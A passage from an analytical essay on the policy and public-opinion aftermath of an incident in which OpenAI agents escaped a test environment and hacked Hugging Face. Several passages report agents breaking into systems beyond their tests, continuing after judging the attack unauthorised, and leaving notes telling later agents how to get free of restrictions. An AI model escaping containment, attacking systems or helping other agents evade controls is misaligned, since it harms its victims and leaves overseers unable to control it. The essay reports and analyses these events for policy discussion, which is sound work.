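Attacks by people can draw attention away from this problem. The Force began by demanding reports about developers' own models, but at its November meeting members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such reporting is worthwhile and overdue. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026. But a bank's report on a criminal who used an AI agent will reveal little about why an agent might break into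 a bank on its own.

### Regulators, legislators and international calls

The FTC has legal powers that the Force lacks. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can use these powers to obtain emails and test results that a company would not volunteer. However, its inquiry is about whether companies treated people unfairly or deceived them, and a model that misbehaves in a private test may not have harmed any consumer.

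The inquiry could also discourage people from investigating or reporting incidents. Stan reports that it covers METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Other researchers may be less willing to do such work if it could lead to a subpoena. Ferguson leads the FTC and helps lead the Force, so OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to report their failures to a group that includes the official investigating them. The FAA asked pilots to do something similar in 1975 and received no reports in six months.

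In Europe, the AI Office is investigating whether OpenAI told it enough about the Hugging Face hack. This is the first real test of how the EU enforces its rules on the most powerful models. The investigation could force OpenAI to disclose facts it excluded from the independent inquiry, but the case may fail over whether the law required OpenAI to report the hack at all. Other governments have reason to want a clear duty to report such incidents. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI has since apologised.

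Some American legislators want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Either ban would give alignment researchers more time, but an American law would not bind developers in China, so supporters would also need an international agreement or a large enough American lead in AI.

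International efforts have so far produced promises. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which had declined to sign Trump's accord. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

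The table separates what was in force in early December 2026 from what people had only promised or proposed.

| Measure | Status | Legal force | Likely effect on the capacity to align |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed | None | More knowledge, and more authority for safety staff, if companies keep their word |
| The Force's demand for incident reports | Issued, with the reporting system still in design | No stated penalty | More agreement on facts, if researchers can see the reports |
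| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | In force, with a request for rehearing | Yes | Less authority for developers to limit or correct their models |
| FTC investigation | Under way | Yes | More facts, but possibly fewer outside investigators |
| EU AI Office investigation | Under way | Yes, though its reach is disputed | More facts, and perhaps a clearer duty to report |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | None unless Congress passes it | More time |
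| Paris Call | Signed | None | Slightly more cooperation |
| UN framework | Proposed | None yet | More cooperation, if the US and China join |

### What security agencies could contribute

Greater state control over AI doesn't necessarily help anyone align it. The designation of Anthropic gave the Pentagon power over a supplier, but it produced no new test or repair, and nobody learned anything from it about how Claude behaves. The FTC and EU investigations also extend state control, but they could at least establish what happened.

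Security agencies have money and skills that alignment research needs. Defence budgets are large, and Congress funds research quickly once it sees a threat, as it did after the anthrax letters. The NSA's specialists know how to find hidden intruders, and spotting an AI agent that has left its test environment takes much the same skill. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice their models' break-ins and could have used the help.

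The agencies can also help protect models from theft. This matters for alignment because a developer can't correct or withdraw a stolen copy, and the thief may remove its safeguards. But preventing theft does little about a misaligned model that the company is running. Agencies that handle secrets could also receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how an agent escaped, so developers would have less excuse for withholding them.

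Governments can involve security officials without keeping everything secret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, promptly published an account of its own incident. Michael's system could work similarly if it sent developers' reports to specialists with no power to punish, and published as much as possible. Making the reports compulsory would take an act of Congress, because the Force has no authority to fine a company that stays silent.

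## Public trust and the dispute over what happened

Congress is more likely to require developers to report incidents if voters want it to. AI incidents could increase public support for such a requirement by turning people against lax rules, or they could leave people unwilling to believe anyone, including officials and researchers with real warnings. American polls from 2026 show widespread distrust of AI, but most of it predated the Hugging Face hack. People who followed the hack closely also disagreed about what it meant.

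### Opinion before and after the hack

YouGov (2026) happened to ask whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly both before and after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Between May 29 and June 1, 65% of 1,604 adult citizens said too quickly. On July 25–27, days after the disclosure, 63% of 1,559 people said the same. The share who did not trust AI to make ethical decisions went from 75% to 73%.

Both changes could be noise. The two polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for a change between them is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The hack could also have moved opinion by a few points without showing up in these polls, and some people probably hadn't heard about it yet. The share who trusted AI's ethics rose from 7% to 11%, slightly more than chance would usually produce, but a hack by runaway models seems unlikely to have caused that.

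Public opinion of AI had been worsening for some time. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), found a smaller rise in worry. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives year-by-year results from Pew, which has the longest record. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has changed little since.

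Two other pollsters repeated questions after the hack. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a large increase in anger at AI, but over more than a year and a half. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found that opinion improved between September and October.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Timing of the two polls | Source |
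|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 22–28, 2026) | Both before the hack | Park |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Both before | Bloomberg Government |
| Worried about increased use of AI | 68% | 73% (June 2026) | Both before | The Star |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (May 29–June 1) | 63% (July 25–27) | One on each side | YouGov |
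| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | One on each side | Rutgers |
| Unfavourable view of AI | 51% (September) | 45% (October 1–5) | Both after | Navigator Research |

Navigator's polls are weak evidence against the view that incidents destroy trust. Favourable views rose from 42% to 46%, overtaking unfavourable ones, around the time Google and OpenAI admitted to more break-ins. If about 1,000 people answered each poll, and Navigator weighted its sample as heavily as YouGov does, chance alone could move either share by nearly 6 points. The 4-point rise in favourable views could therefore be noise, and the fall in unfavourable views is borderline evidence of a real change.

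September may also have been the outlier. Among Republicans, favourable views led unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, trailed by 1 in September and led by 15 in October. Men aged 55 and over followed the same pattern. Either the summer's warnings temporarily worried these groups, or Navigator drew an unrepresentative sample in September. President Trump's meeting with AI companies may have reassured some Republicans, though 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

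Combining different pollsters' results to fill the gaps is risky because small differences in wording matter. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10 and found that 47% were more concerned than excited. Pew's figure in June, before the hack, was 52%, but the difference may not reflect a fall in concern, because AP-NORC asked about AI's effect on how people get information and Pew asked about daily life. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of people thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally.

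Similar questions about the speed of AI development got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October. These figures show no sign of a large change after the hack, though two polls can't establish a trend.

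Job losses and local data centres affect people more directly than a break-in at a company most of them have never used. Half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. In YouGov's poll before the hack, 60% opposed a new data centre in their community. The ABC poll suggests that people also worry about hacking, since 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. But without an earlier result for the same question, the poll can't show that the break-ins raised the 73% figure.

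### Trust in AI, its makers and the government

Distrust of AI doesn't stop people from using it. In YouGov's poll of February 13–16, 58% had little or no trust in AI, and AP-NORC found that only 9% were very confident that information from AI was reliable. Yet Navigator reports that 56% use AI every week, up seven points since December.

People don't trust the companies much either. Semafor reports a Bentley-Gallup survey in which only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. But in October, more than two months after the hack, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Most of this distrust therefore can't be a considered judgement on how either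 man handled an incident.

Confidence in the government is also low, though this seems to have little to do with AI incidents. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. AP-NORC found that trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16% between 2024 and 2026, and that trust in federal information about jobs, abortion and elections fell by similar amounts. A federal report on an AI accident would have to overcome this wider distrust.

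### Whether distrust hurts

There is good evidence that distrust of AI goes along with support for outside checks. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, found that people would accept AI in some medical tasks but largely wanted a human to review its work.

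These opinions may not lead to laws. In Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration. This could give either party a reason to compete for those voters, or it could mean few people will base their vote on AI.

The evidence that distrust extends to safety warnings is mostly anecdotal. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a technology columnist describes the response to a post about a worrying OpenAI report that an agent had apparently left notes telling later agents how to get free of the company's restrictions. Some people on Bluesky replied that this was a sales pitch, or that software has no intentions and so there was nothing to worry about. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* argues at greater length that the alarm was overdone. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax".

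But people can distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus is scathing about the industry but still calls the hack a wake-up call, and argues that companies will slow down only if they are liable for the harm they cause. None of these polls tracked trust in AI safety researchers before and after an incident, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

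Of the polls taken before the hack, YouGov's came closest to measuring whom the public believes. It asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence. Half of respondents disagreed and 22% agreed. But many people who worry about AI would also reject a statement that strong, so the result is weak evidence.

### Misaligned AI, careless company or hype

Part of the dispute over the hack was about its cause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw it as a case of misaligned AI. She writes that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best of them still don't know how to prevent it (Toner, 2026). Others blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the hack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because the company had removed many of its usual protections for the test.

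The law professor Kate Klonick sided mostly with the second group and also accused OpenAI of hype. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the company's apology was also an advertisement, because it described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, although it could have described a badly built test environment instead. She doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the hack. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself, so that even a warning helps to sell the product.

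Klonick worries that a mistaken account of what happened will lead to laws that address the wrong problem. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers report safety incidents and build ways to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks the real problem was a company that cut corners and faced no outside oversight, whereas a kill switch addresses an overpowerful machine. Rules are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them, as with cookie notices on websites. Klonick would prefer mandatory reporting, independent audits of test environments, security standards for internal tests, and liability to third parties.

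Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, replies that the marketing theory makes little sense. OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and the police got involved. Any benefit from looking powerful seems small compared with the harm of showing customers that it can't control its product. Pausing training, as OpenAI said it did, is also an expensive way to advertise. This reply works best against people who think OpenAI invented the incident, but Klonick claims only that OpenAI made the best of a real one, as companies do all the time.

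The misalignment and carelessness accounts are compatible. A weak test environment explains how the models got out, but not why they tried to, or why some carried on after identifying the attack as probably unauthorised. Klonick wrote that "someone left the door open" four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, when it was already known that the models had found a previously unknown software flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier holds all three views. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) calls the hack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, and says it also reveals a general problem with models that do what people ask in ways nobody wants.

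Klonick's proposals would help whichever account is right, because audits and reporting are as useful for dealing with a misaligned model as with a careless company. The doubts about kill switches are also reasonable, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked anyone, and a company is unlikely to switch off a system it thinks is working properly. However, the proposed act would require reporting, which Klonick wants.

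People worried about misalignment can also claim too much. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned soon after the hack that it did not prove current alignment methods had failed, because OpenAI might not have applied them to every model involved. If campaigners overstated the case and later evidence contradicted them, they would look foolish and people might ignore their next warning.

### How Hugging Face told the story

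Hugging Face, the victim, also had a commercial interest in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how the company used the break-in to argue for open-weight models, which are an important part of its business. Hugging Face said it had asked leading closed models for help but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The company's chief executive shared a comment praising the Chinese model's "heroic stand".

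Alexander accepts the facts but disputes that an AI saved the day. OpenAI's models had achieved all their aims and left before GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the records of the attack, and GLM-5.2 did not identify the attacker. The rescue story also suited OpenAI, because it is less embarrassing than one in which nobody stopped the attack.

The story soon became political. Within about a week, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for cyber defence, which Platformer regards mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Hugging Face had a real complaint, because safeguards that can't distinguish a victim from an attacker leave victims worse off. But the same episode could support restrictions on open models, since developers can't withdraw a downloaded model from someone who uses it to attack.

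### Whether a mild first incident is reassuring

In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen gives one reason to worry more after the hack and two reasons to worry less. The hack came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, but the Chinese model seemed to have defended Hugging Face well, and as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He calls the net effect "indeterminate".

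Alexander thinks the first comfort depends on Hugging Face's version of events and the second on a mistake. A patient diagnosed with cancer shouldn't conclude that it is mild because the first symptom was a slight cough, and people shouldn't relax because the edge of a hurricane brings only light rain. The first sign shows that the danger exists, but people already have better evidence of how bad it can get.

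Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in response to evidence, helps to show where the two men differ. Someone might be unsure whether AI systems will attack people on their own and, if so, whether the attacks will get worse as the systems get stronger. In the table below, the second column shows the chance she gives each of three possibilities, and the third shows how likely she thinks a mild incident would be in each case. To update her beliefs after a mild incident, she multiplies the two columns, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 25%.

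| Possibility | Chance before | Chance of seeing a mild incident | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real danger | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Real, but stays mild | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Real, and gets much worse | 25% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

After a mild incident, she is 90% sure that the danger is real, up from 50%. If it is real, the chance that it will get much worse has fallen slightly, from 50% to 44%, so Cowen is right that the lack of harm is some comfort. But the overall chance that the danger is real and will get much worse has risen from 25% to 40%, so she should be more worried, as Alexander says.

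The answer depends on her starting beliefs and on how a growing danger would begin. If she had been certain that the danger was real, with even odds on whether it would get worse, she would have learned from the same incident only that it was mild, and she should worry a little less. A mild incident is also good news if a growing danger would probably have done serious damage the first time. In this example, she should worry less if she thinks a danger that will get much worse has a below 20% chance, instead of a 40% chance, of causing only a mild incident at first.

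Alexander has the better argument about AI, because weaker systems should do less damage than stronger ones even if the danger is growing. Still, the models in the hack were trying to pass a test, and there was no sign that causing damage was itself a goal. That is mildly reassuring about these models, though a stronger model with an equally narrow goal could do much more harm while pursuing it.

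### Fake evidence and false claims of fakery

In all these disagreements, people started from roughly the same facts. AI could make it harder to agree even on those, by producing convincing fakes or by giving people an excuse to dismiss real evidence as fake. In AP-NORC's survey, only 20% said it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate, and 35% thought AI would make false information harder to correct. These are people's impressions, but experiments have tested some of the effects.

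Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed a fake video of Barack Obama to people in a British sample of 2,005. The video was more likely to leave them uncertain than to fool them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, studied false claims of fakery in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, with invented responses from the politicians. Calling a true story fake won a politician more support than apologising or saying nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

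The experiments were about politicians, so applying their results to AI accidents is a guess. But the evidence for the Hugging Face hack consists of logs, transcripts and companies' own statements, which are closer to a written report than to a video. A developer that falsely denied such a hack might therefore persuade more people than Waymo could if it denied that its cars had driven into closed lanes in front of witnesses. Video may not remain as persuasive, though, now that AI can fake it so well.

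People argued about what the hack meant even though OpenAI admitted what its models had done. That argument is more likely to end than the one over where Covid-19 came from, because OpenAI kept the transcripts and let outside investigators read many of them.
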